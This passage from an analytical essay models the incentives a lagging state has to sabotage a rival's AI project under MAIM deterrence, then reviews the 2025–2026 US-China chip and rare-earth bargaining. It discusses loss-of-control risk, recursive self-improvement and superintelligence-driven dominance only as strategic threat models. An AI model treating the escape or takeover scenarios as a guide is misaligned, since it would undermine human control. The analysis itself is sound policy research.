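In the earlier example of a sudden shift, F's chance of winning a war falls from 0.4 to 0.1. F's position is worth 3.0 if the present balance lasts and at most 1.0 if the shift goes ahead, so stopping the shift is worth at least 2.0 to F. (The 3.0 is cautious, because a follower that kept half of the stake would have 5.0.) Suppose that F rules out a general war because L has nuclear weapons, and that F would lose 0.3 by attempting sabotage. Sabotage is then worthwhile if its chance of success is above 0.15.

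The danger that L will lose control of its AI gives F a separate motive for sabotage. Suppose F trusts L's promises completely, but thinks there is a 20% chance that L will lose control and that F will lose everything from next year onwards. Those later years are worth 2.7 to F, so its expected loss is 0.54. Sabotage is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 56%. Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference would not weaken this motive, but good evidence that the AI was safe would.

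L may not be deterred even if F is willing to attack. The stake is fixed in this model, so L gains the 2.0 that F loses. If the project costs L 0.5 and F will certainly try to sabotage it, L should still go ahead unless the sabotage has more than a 75% chance of success.

| Chance that sabotage would succeed | Does F sabotage the project? | Does L start the project? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | No | Yes |
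| Between 0.15 and 0.75 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 0.75 | Yes | No |

In the middle row, F's threat fails even though it is fully credible. This resembles an objection that Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised within weeks of the proposal. They argued that a state that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is attacked, so it might as well continue. In the example, L saves only the 0.5 by not starting. Once L has spent that, any chance of success makes continuing worthwhile.

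But a country could halt a recursion without closing the data centres involved, which could go on serving ordinary customers, whereas an attack might destroy them. If successful sabotage would cost L a further 0.5 in lost business, L is deterred when the sabotage has more than a 60% chance of success, or more than 80% if L has already paid for the project. The RAND objection is therefore strongest against precise sabotage that spoils a single training run, and weaker against attacks on buildings and power supplies, which are also the riskiest for the attacker.

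Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if it doesn't stop the leader. The leader would have to devote money and computing power to protection, and it might choose less alarming methods of research. They also doubt that any government would persist against determined opposition whatever the consequences. The first part of this reply is convincing, but it describes a threat that slows the race rather than preventing it.

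### What the follower can demand

If sabotage has an 80% chance of success, F can expect 2.3 from attempting it, so it should refuse any settlement worth less. L can't satisfy F by promising it a generous share of the stake after the shift, because L would then have no reason to keep that promise. L can instead offer to slow or stop the project, or to prove that no such project exists.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states "leverage to demand transparency", including inspections. This aim is more modest than Aschenbrenner's lopsided cap on computing power or Amodei's hope that adversaries will give up competing, because the follower is asking the leader to keep the balance of power roughly as it is.

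The follower's leverage is also temporary. As the three RAND researchers pointed out, a state that finishes its superintelligence before its rival attacks may be able to prevent the attack. The follower has to make its demand while sabotage can still work, which may be before it has good evidence that sabotage is necessary.

AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney note that US politicians might find it humiliating to accept limits under a Chinese threat. In a later review for IAPS, Delaney suggests that Washington could say it is slowing down because of its own safety concerns. It could give that reason publicly even if China had helped to force the settlement.

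### Seeing a project in time

Fearon and Powell treat a shift in power as something that happens to the two states, as when one economy grows faster than the other. But a government or company chooses to start an AI project. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro studied shifts that result from a state's choice in *Known Unknowns* (2014), where one state decides whether to build up its arms and the other decides whether to attack first.

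They find that the threat of a preventive attack deters the programme, and no attack takes place, if two conditions hold. The expected shift in power has to be large compared with what the rival would lose by attacking, or the rival will put up with it. The rival also has to be likely to see the programme. If the programme might escape notice, the state building it may be tempted to complete it in secret and present its rival with the result. The rival knows this, and may attack on ambiguous evidence.

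One of Debs and Monteiro's results is a problem for MAIM. The more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming at all. The same is true in the sabotage example. If sabotage has a 30% chance of working, F should hold back until it is at least 50% sure that L has begun a dangerous project. If the chance is 80%, F needs to be only 19% sure. Their main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States could defeat Iraq easily, so it did not need to be certain about Iraqi weapons before invading.

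AI projects on the scale the proposal describes probably meet the first condition, if superintelligence would do what Hendrycks and his co-authors expect. The second is harder to judge. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Security at most AI companies is poor, so foreign spies can learn what goes on inside them.

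Jason Ross Arnold doubts that this is enough. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress because new algorithms can matter as much as new facilities. DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. Counting chips can also cause false alarms. If China stockpiled them for a national cloud computing service, American analysts might conclude that it was racing to superintelligence.

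Even a fairly good chance of detection can be too low to deter L. If F has an 80% chance of noticing the project and a 90% chance of stopping it once noticed, its overall chance of stopping the project is 72%, but L is deterred only if that chance is above 75%. L can lower the chance further by understating its progress, which is the opposite of what Aschenbrenner's plan requires.

Arnold also thinks China can watch American labs more easily than the United States can watch Chinese ones, because American companies are less secure and the Chinese state faces fewer limits in catching spies. This helps MAIM work against an American lead, which China has to detect, but it makes mutual restraint harder, because Washington would have to trust, on less evidence, that China was also holding back.

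Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this would be true of any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposal. They expect inspections to help. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that this is circular, because a state needs to see a project before it can threaten to attack it, yet the proposal relies on that threat to obtain the inspections. A state could instead threaten things it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or assets outside AI, but Abecassis warns that governments resist this kind of blackmail.

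The problem seems less circular than he suggests. China doesn't need perfect evidence to make a useful threat, since in the example a suspicion of 19% is enough to justify sabotage. If the side that is ahead were innocent, it would then gain from inviting inspectors, and China could learn something from a refusal. Inspections would still have to overcome the conflict between monitoring and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe, and the suspicion that makes inspections attractive could also start a war before anyone had arranged them.

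### Unclear red lines

A nuclear attack is a single event, but AI improves continuously. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask at what point on the way to superintelligence China would decide the United States had gone too far. An American company could add chips and automate a little more of its research each month without taking any step that seemed worth a confrontation.

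Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion, in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without human help, is a clear enough line and plainly justifies disruption. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. MIRI thinks waiting for a recursion would be too late, because it might run faster than a foreign government could identify it and respond. A company could also have a system capable of recursion before using it that way. Training a model to write better software also makes it better at AI research, and developers often improve a model considerably after its main training.

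Abecassis would therefore draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Inspectors could count chips and data centres without reading anyone's code. But such a line would hold back useful AI along with dangerous AI, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors want ordinary development to continue.

Their other answer is that deterrence can work without a precise line. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that nobody has brought down the US power grid with a cyberattack, although the US government has never said exactly how much damage would provoke a nuclear response. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, writes that precision also has disadvantages, because an opponent can safely go right up to a published line and leaders who want to keep their options open often fail to enforce one.

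The model partly supports both sides of this dispute. F tolerated a gradual decline in the earlier example because L compensated it at every step. Without compensation, F loses 0.45 over time from even a step that lowers its chance of winning by 0.05, and sabotage is worthwhile if it has more than a 67% chance of permanently undoing that loss.

### Escalation

In most of the well-known preventive attacks on weapons programmes, a strong state attacked a weaker one. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran could do little damage in return. MAIM requires the weaker side to attack the stronger, and both have nuclear weapons. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites, when the United States had an enormous military advantage and China had no bomb. They decided against it, and China tested its first bomb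 in October 1964.

Suppose sabotage carries a 10% risk of a war in which F would lose everything, valued at 10. Sabotage now needs a 65% chance of success before F will try it. If the risk of war is 17%, sabotage isn't worth trying even if it is certain to work.

The leader faces the same risk. If L would also lose 10 in a war, a 10% chance of war is worse for L than losing the project. At a 70% chance of success, L would go ahead if sabotage carried no risk of war, but with that risk it prefers to stop. The danger of escalation makes F's threat harder to believe, but more frightening if L believes it. Abecassis similarly distinguishes a threat to spoil a project, which is fairly stable but may be too weak, from a threat to punish the country more widely, which could be strong enough but is much more dangerous.

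Hendrycks and Khoja think small steps would reduce the danger, because each one warns the side that is ahead and gives it a chance to back down. Delaney agrees that China is unlikely to go straight from speeches to missile strikes. He notes that Beijing has issued many "final warnings" without following through, so early, limited sabotage might be the only way to convince Washington that a new one was serious.

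The example of the power grid, however, shows how the United States might deter China from sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear policy, under which a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. If that vague threat protects power stations, it might protect data centres too. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative to MAIM in which the United States promises massive retaliation, strengthens its data centres and hides how far its AI has advanced. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits.

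Threatening to retaliate in kind would probably not be enough to deter a Chinese attack, because China would lose less than the United States if each destroyed the other's AI industry. Mueller compares this to a chess exchange in which the state that is behind gladly trades its rook for its opponent's queen. Washington would have to threaten something China valued more, but such a threat is harder to believe when the original attack was small or when nobody can prove who carried it out.

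Hendrycks and Khoja say that uncertainty about the attacker doesn't affect MAIM, because the leader loses its project whoever is responsible. Their argument applies less to the bargaining than to the damage, since a follower that wants inspections has to say that it is behind the threat. The leader could also blame the wrong country. Delaney thinks Russia might have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia can't compete in AI itself. An agreement between the US and China would not remove the danger of Russian sabotage.

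### Recovery after an attack

A state whose project is attacked can start again. MIRI notes that developers closely track a model's performance during training and can go back to an earlier version if something goes wrong. Physical attacks would have to reach hardware in many places. In war games Abecassis has watched, including one based on AI 2027, the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects throughout, but both kept advancing, more slowly. He calls this a limited sample, but he had not seen a game in which sabotage stopped AI development altogether.

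Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's projects depend on expensive, concentrated hardware and on supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. Moving to protected sites would take time and money, and the leader would fall behind during the move. The RAND researchers, however, argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

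Delaying the shift is worth much less to F than stopping it permanently. With the discount factor of 0.9, F gains 0.2 from a one-year delay, 0.38 from two years and 0.82 from five. F loses 0.3 by carrying out the sabotage, so an attack that delays the leader by only a year leaves F worse off, even if it is certain to work.

Sabotage that involves only a small loss for F is different because F can repeat it. If F loses 0.05 by holding the leader back for a year, it can do so every year, lose 0.5 in total, and keep the whole 2.0. Mueller warns that defences that make an attack unlikely to succeed won't discourage an attacker who loses almost nothing by trying. The war games that Abecassis describes may have ended in continuous sabotage for this reason.

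Sabotage that delays the leader can also let the follower catch up. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. If sabotage had delayed American developers by six months while Chinese developers kept working, the two countries would have been level. If the American lead had been two years, the same attack would have left the United States 18 months ahead. A bigger lead gives the follower a stronger motive for sabotage but makes any single attack less useful for catching up.

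Stealing the leader's AI would close the gap without destroying anything. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the proposal counts theft as a maiming attack because it narrows the capability gap between the two states. Theft is also much less likely to start a war. But Delaney observes that China might not have enough computing power to compete even with the same models, and stealing a system would not reduce the danger that someone loses control of it.

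After Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret nuclear weapons programme. If the follower sabotaged an American AI project, that project might also become larger and more secret, making further sabotage harder. The delay from sabotage is most valuable if the two governments use it to negotiate.

### Whether the follower would hold back too

China's threat to sabotage American AI projects would work only if the United States believed that stopping them would prevent the sabotage, since otherwise it would gain nothing by stopping. The United States would also have to believe that China wouldn't use the pause to take the lead.

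When sabotage has an 80% chance of success, L loses only 0.1 on average by going ahead rather than stopping. If L would lose 2.0 should it stop and F secretly overtake it, a 5% chance of that happening would cancel L's reason for stopping. If sabotage were certain to succeed, L could accept a risk of up to 25%, so L needs to trust F more when the threat of sabotage is weaker.

Delaney argues that a Chinese government frightened enough of superintelligence to attack American data centres would probably accept limits on its own research in exchange for limits on American research. If it attacked while continuing to race, it could expect a violent reaction. This argument is persuasive if Beijing mainly fears that somebody will lose control of AI, but less so if it mainly fears American domination, a problem that a Chinese superintelligence would solve.

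The mutual part of MAIM is meant to cover that case. The United States could sabotage a Chinese project just as China could sabotage an American one, so neither would have to rely on the other's word. But each must be able to find the other's project, and China is hard to observe, so this protection is weaker for the United States.

Delaney also raises the possibility of American companies training their AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block attempts to build a successor without that rule. This built-in promise might reassure Beijing without stopping American research. However, Washington may not want to bind itself that firmly, and China would need a way to check what the AI had learned.

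### Belief and capability

China's motive for sabotage depends on what its leaders think an American superintelligence could do. Mueller argues that their expectations matter more for stability than what the technology can do. Even if a first strike that disarmed China were impossible, as Fearon believes, China might still attack because its leaders thought the United States would soon be capable of one.

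The reverse could also happen. Suppose F expects its nuclear weapons to keep its chance of winning a war at 0.3 after the shift. Stopping the shift is then worth only 0.2, so a loss of 0.3 from sabotage outweighs the benefit even if the sabotage is certain to succeed. If Chinese leaders accepted Fearon's argument, they would lose the leverage that Hendrycks and his co-authors expect them to have. Washington would then have less to fear from racing and would also gain less from it.

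Hendrycks and Khoja think intelligence agencies will understand the stakes, because their job already includes spying on a rival's technology and preparing to disrupt it. China therefore probably has plans for sabotage. Its leadership might not carry them out, though, because data centres are normal, legal businesses and attacking them would break with long-standing practice. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that Mutual Assured Destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

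In late 2025, IAPS published Delaney's attempt to estimate how likely this is. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months and, if they do, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

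The result is sensitive to small changes in the inputs. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%. The calculation also counts only cases in which attacks take place, so it leaves out the outcome that would suit the theory best, in which the threat alone persuades Washington not to race. Delaney recognises this possibility, and adds that the United States might instead race where China couldn't see it.

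### Resilience instead of sabotage

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, from early 2026, proposes an alternative he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI. Each would closely monitor the other's progress and try not to fall far behind. Above all, each would make its AI industry and the rest of its society better able to withstand attacks and accidents, for instance by dispersing data centres and strengthening cyber defences. Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy also relies on resilience.

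Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, which was stable because neither side could gain by striking first. MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. He and his RAND colleagues had warned that it could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja find such comparisons with nuclear deterrence unhelpful, since they never claimed that MAIM works by retaliation. But Mazarr's objection doesn't depend on the comparison, because both sides have a reason to act early if each has to attack before the other's project is finished and neither knows when that will be.

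The main disagreement is about how suddenly power would shift. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so no single advance would leave a rival helpless. A new drug or weapon would still need testing and factories. If he is right, China has little reason to sabotage American AI, and better defences would make both countries safer. But if recursive self-improvement can turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, his plan would take away China's easiest way to stop it, leaving China to choose between submission and a larger war. Mazarr acknowledges that his argument would change if a single threshold of that kind appeared.

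### Staying competitive under the threat of sabotage

Alongside deterrence, Hendrycks and colleagues advise the United States to stay competitive by securing its supply of drones, attracting skilled researchers from abroad, and making advanced AI chips at home, because a war over Taiwan could cut off its main supply of them. They also advise it to keep dangerous AI and the chips to run it away from terrorists.

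Some of this is in tension with MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja say the fragile chip supply is one thing that makes AI projects vulnerable, so American chip factories would weaken China's threat. Delaney points to a similar conflict over security. For MAIM to work, AI companies should not have the strictest protection, so that China can see what they are doing and could disrupt them without missiles, but weaker security would also make it easier for China to steal their models. Security that keeps out terrorists but not a major intelligence service might satisfy both aims, although AI companies would be reluctant to stop at that level.

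The advice makes sense for a country that wants to avoid falling behind. A defender of the proposal says in the same discussion that the gap between countries matters, not how advanced either is. If the United States and China improve at about the same rate, neither has much reason to attack. A domestic chip industry would also help the United States recover if a war over Taiwan began for other reasons.

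It makes less sense for a country that is already ahead and wants to use its lead to get better terms. In the running example, war costs L 0.2, so L's threat becomes credible when its chance of winning rises above 0.70. If sabotage costs F 0.3 and has an 80% chance of success, F gains from sabotage once it expects L's chance of winning to rise above about 0.72, even if L gives up the current year's entire stake as compensation. Almost any lead large enough to give L leverage would therefore also give F a reason to sabotage it.

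If sabotage cost F 1.0 instead of 0.3, L's chance of winning could rise to about 0.82 before F had a reason to attack. L could then use its threat of war to raise its share from 0.5 to about 0.62. A leader that wants leverage therefore has to raise the cost of sabotage, by protecting its data centres or threatening to retaliate. MAIM instead calls for leaving the data centres vulnerable.

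## US government strategy and the chip negotiations with China

Aschenbrenner, Amodei, and Hendrycks and his co-authors all explain what a lead in AI would let one government demand from another. In its strategy documents of 2024 and 2025, the US government calls for a lead just as firmly but hardly discusses what to ask of China. The US negotiated with China in those years, while American companies were ahead in both chips and models. It gave up several restrictions, partly to regain access to minerals that American factories depended on.

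### What the official documents want a lead for

President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* on 24 October 2024, about two weeks after Amodei published his essay. Its three objectives are to lead the world in developing safe AI, to use AI for national security, and to build international rules for AI. According to the memorandum, a lead would help by "unlocking economic growth, and avoiding strategic surprise", and by allowing like-minded countries to limit misuse together.

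Neither the memorandum's objectives nor its section on international rules names anything China should do or accept. The closest it comes is instructing the State Department to write, within 120 days, a strategy that includes "guidance on engaging with competitors". That deadline fell in February 2025, a month after Biden left office. The memorandum also has a classified annex on countering adversaries' use of AI, which may go further.

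In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to study the security effects of trade with China, went further than the memorandum. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, with the stated goal of "U.S. AGI leadership". The commissioners propose multiyear contracts for AI companies and top priority for the project's supplies, but they don't propose using AGI in negotiations. They mention leverage elsewhere, as something the West might lose. They expect Beijing to try to "reduce Western leverage in the event of a conflict", and they warn that China is making other countries more dependent on its goods and materials.

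*America's AI Action Plan*, published by the Trump White House in July 2025, has the most ambitious aim, "global dominance". It argues that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan explains how to turn an advantage into an agreement, but only with allies. Countries that join an American "AI alliance" can buy American chips, models and software, while those that sell China what the United States withholds may face "secondary tariffs". Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) says that any American hegemony in AI would probably rest on "enormous market power".

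The plan's chapter on diplomacy proposes "denying" adversaries access to advanced computing. It lists no concession they could make to end the denial. In an annotated edition of the plan from the think tank CNAS (2025), one expert writes that the United States already has "clear leadership or leverage at virtually every level of the AI stack", but sees a tension in publicly calling for dominance.

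### Denial and leverage

Denial means keeping a technology from a rival to slow the rival down. The leader demands nothing, and the policy can work even if the two governments never speak. Leverage requires a demand, and the rival has to believe that the restriction will end if it agrees and continue if it refuses.

In the running example, suppose chip controls keep p at 0.65 when it would otherwise have fallen to 0.55. Both values are below the credibility threshold of 0.7, so L can't extract anything by threatening war. But a war would be worth 0.45 to L instead of 0.35, so the controls leave L better off if a war starts for some other reason. A government that wants only this protection doesn't need to tell China its terms.

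L can't easily use one restriction for both purposes, because it has to lift the restriction to get a concession in return. Suppose a chip ban leaves F worse off by 0.08 of the stake, 0.05 because its armed forces fall behind and 0.03 because its economy does. L gains the 0.05 but loses 0.01 in sales, so it would lift the ban for any concession worth more than 0.04. F would concede up to 0.08.

Suppose the chips matter much more to military power, so that F loses 0.30 on that account instead of 0.05. L should then refuse any concession below 0.29, and F would concede up to 0.33. The smallest concession L will accept has risen about sevenfold, but the room for agreement is still 0.04 because it comes entirely from the commercial benefits. If advanced chips are as decisive as Aschenbrenner and Amodei believe, a government should want far more than a promise to buy soybeans before selling them.

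### The bargaining of 2025

In early April 2025, Trump announced steep tariffs on most of the world. The United States and China then raised tariffs on each other until US tariffs reached 145% and Chinese tariffs 125%. On 4 April, China also began to require export licences for seven rare-earth metals and the magnets made from them. Carmakers and weapons manufacturers use these magnets in motors, missiles and fighter aircraft, and China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths. A few days later, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within earlier export limits. Nvidia expected to lose about $5.5 billion on inventory and orders.

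The shortage of magnets soon hurt American industry, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May. That month, negotiators in Geneva agreed to cut the tariffs. But the Trump administration accused China of holding back rare-earth licences and suspended exports of chip-design software. After further talks in London in June, China agreed to allow more magnet exports and the US let the software exports resume.

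In mid-July, Nvidia announced that the administration had promised to license the H20 after all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the chip was part of the deal over magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration had used the restriction as leverage in the Geneva and London negotiations. About a week later, the White House published the Action Plan, which called for denying adversaries computing power.

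Lutnick also wanted H20 sales to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Such dependence would give Washington leverage later. The Chinese authorities may have understood this, since they questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it.

Both governments escalated again in the autumn. On 29 September, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. Ten days later, China announced much broader controls on rare earths that covered even foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese material. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff.

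Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, Washington suspended its new ownership rule for a year in exchange for China suspending its October rare-earth controls. China also promised general licences for American users of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. Washington halved the 20% tariff it had imposed over the fentanyl trade. China agreed to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year, slightly less than it had bought in 2024.

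On 8 December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20. Neither government announced a Chinese concession in return. The chips have to pass through the United States for testing and, as *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains, would presumably incur a 25% tariff on arrival, which would benefit the US Treasury. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the change official. Officials would now judge each export application separately instead of presuming that they would refuse it.

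### Summits and new restrictions in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before the end of November. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments extended the truce to 10 January 2027. Bessent said that China was keeping its promise on soybeans but falling short on other farm goods (ChinaTechNews, *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). In November, Beijing extended its suspension of the newer rare-earth controls to match the truce (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026).

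The leaders also began to make agreements about AI itself. In September, they decided to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). At their November meeting in Shenzhen, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent called this one of the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

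The promise about military decisions binds both countries equally, and neither government has announced a way to check whether the other is keeping it. It resembles one from November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A country doesn't need to be ahead to get promises like these, because both sides want them. Bessent said the competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement. He wanted American laboratories to keep their lead, but as a defence against Chinese models that attackers were using to break into computer systems.

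On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, the US government closed a large gap in its chip controls. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres, including types they could not import. Under the new rule, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes, exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s, and linked data centres count together. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials see a risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned customers there can qualify for an exemption.

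According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. The announcement contains no demand that China could meet to have the rule withdrawn, so the rule serves to deny access rather than to bargain. Washington could still use it as leverage. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February, to obtain licences, and the truce expires in January, so American negotiators could offer those licences in exchange for minerals.

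According to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), the Trump administration began closing loopholes after a spying scandal led Nvidia's chief executive to resign. China vowed to retaliate against the new curbs. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the curbs to strain the truce.

### What each side gave up

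By late November 2026, the United States had reversed its ban on the H20, suspended the ownership rule, cut a tariff and offered China a better chip than any it could legally buy before the dispute. China had suspended its October controls and was on course to buy the promised soybeans. But AsiaOne reports that rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated, that China had made only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases, and that it had not released two Americans whose detention Washington considers wrongful. Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group concluded that the United States had strategically "gained nothing". Trivium China's Even Rogers Pay was more positive, saying that keeping relations stable after the midterm elections and the Nvidia scandal was an achievement.

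China deliberately held back. Shen Weizhong, a former Foreign Ministry official, told Reuters that Beijing had learned not to fulfil a promise all at once. Delivering in small steps protects a country that doubts its rival will keep a bargain, and the rule that took effect during the summit gave Beijing a new reason for doubt.

The size of the AI lead doesn't explain these concessions. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind in 2025, and it is hard to see how any change in that gap could have led Washington to ban the H20 in April and allow it in July. The need for magnets explains that reversal much better, and Lutnick and Bessent both described the reversal as part of the bargaining. At Busan, each side mainly rolled back restrictions it had announced within the previous five weeks.

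The H200 decision fits neither explanation well, since China announced nothing in return. Nvidia's commercial interest and the hope of keeping Chinese customers dependent probably mattered more. If so, the policy had achieved little by November 2026, when Bessent reported "a paucity of orders". He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind. Beijing may prefer years of worse chips to relying on a country that has already banned one chip and then reversed the ban. If Chinese companies use fewer American chips, Washington can get less by offering or withholding them.

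### How rare earths offset the chip lead

The bargaining model can represent the dispute if a complete economic break replaces war. Then p is L's chance of getting its way in a break, and c_L is L's economic loss from it. The American lead in chips raises p, but American dependence on Chinese minerals raises c_L. Suppose L loses 0.20 in a break if minerals keep flowing and 0.35 if F cuts them off. As before, L starts with half the stake, so its threat is credible only if a break is worth more than 0.50 to L.

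| L's chance of getting its way, p | Value of a break to L, minerals flowing | Value of a break to L, minerals cut off | Most F could take by acting first, minerals cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

At p = 0.80, L's threat is credible while minerals are flowing but becomes a bluff once F can cut them off. F can even gain slightly despite being behind, because if it stops the shipments and leaves L to decide whether to escalate, L will accept any loss that leaves it with at least 0.45. China did something like this in April and October 2025. It could withhold rare earths on its own, and the United States then had to make concessions to get them back or face a wider economic conflict.

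The lead was probably still worth having. At p = 0.65, F could take 0.20 instead of 0.05. A lead may therefore limit what the leader has to concede, even if it brings no new concessions. This benefit is hard to find in the diplomatic record because nobody can observe what China would have demanded if the United States had had no lead in chips.

Both countries are trying to reduce their dependence on each other. In July 2025, the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which owns the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. If the United States finds other suppliers while Chinese companies still need its chips, c_L falls back to 0.20 and the US threat becomes credible again. If China catches up in chips first, leverage shifts in its favour. Bessent's estimate that China will need "many years" to catch up in chips favours the United States,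 but mines and refineries also take years to build.

Minerals also affect military strength. Missiles and aircraft need the same magnets, so a long shortage would make a war more expensive for the United States and make lost weapons hardest to replace when the military needed them. The mineral dependence could therefore offset the chip lead in a military crisis too, although governments can stockpile enough magnets for weapons much more easily than for a whole car industry.

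### Restrictions that may or may not be for sale

Washington restricted Nvidia's H20 chip, citing national security, then traded the restriction away three months later. This showed Beijing that a security rule might be negotiable and gave it a reason to look for something to trade. In November 2026, officials presented the rule on remote access as purely a matter of security, but Beijing can't easily tell whether a concession would change it.

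*China extends pause on US tariffs* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Chinese experts urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as "bargaining leverage". The experts saw the restrictions as a way to extract concessions, whatever American officials called them. Washington would get more from a threat if it said which controls were permanent and what would end the rest, but it would then be admitting that some of its security rules were negotiable.

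### A small lead and leaky controls

Those who believe that a lead brings leverage can answer that the United States never had the kind of lead they mean. A gap of about six months may leave p well below the credibility threshold. A threat to cut off chip sales is also weak if the target can rent chips abroad.

The export controls did have large gaps. In May 2025, the administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that Biden had introduced in January. According to Morrison Foerster, companies were then unsure for a long time which parts still applied. A year later, officials had to issue guidance confirming that exporters still needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that this requirement dated from 2023. In the Action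 Plan, the White House acknowledged that the United States and its allies restricted exports of the main chipmaking machines but not of many of the components used in them. Anthropic cites similar gaps in arguing for much tighter controls.

This is a reasonable defence, and the new rule will test part of it. If the rule works and the American lead grows, Beijing may be more willing to deal. But the defence assumes that the United States can decide by itself how strictly to enforce its controls. In 2025 the United States relaxed some controls because China could stop American factories, and the largest Chinese escalation came ten days after the Bureau had tightened its rules. Stricter enforcement might have widened the lead over several years, but China might also have responded by cutting off minerals within weeks. Before tightening further, an administration would need to know how long American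 industry could last without Chinese magnets.

China was only partly responsible for the looseness of the chip controls. American companies and allied governments had protested against the AI Diffusion Rule, and Nvidia wanted to sell its chips. A president willing to resist that pressure could have enforced the controls more strictly even if the balance between the US and China had stayed the same.

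### What a trade dispute can show about a decisive lead

The dispute is evidence against the idea that each extra month of lead brings somewhat better terms. The United States was ahead throughout, yet it gave up restrictions to get back supplies it had been able to buy freely a few months before. The dispute is much weaker evidence about whether a decisive lead would bring leverage, because people who expected leverage only above a high threshold and people who expected none at all would both have predicted this outcome.

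Washington threatened to withhold chips and raise tariffs, but it did not threaten to use AI against China. A government with far more advanced AI than its rival could threaten much worse. It might also use the AI to design motors that need no rare earths. This would remove the dependence that weakened the US position in 2025, though the country would still need factories to build the motors.

The demands were also smaller. The two countries were arguing over tariffs, minerals and farm goods such as sorghum and beef, and either could reverse most of its concessions within weeks. Chinese leaders would presumably resist a lasting cap on their computing power, or a demand to stop competing in AI, much more strongly than they resisted buying farm goods.

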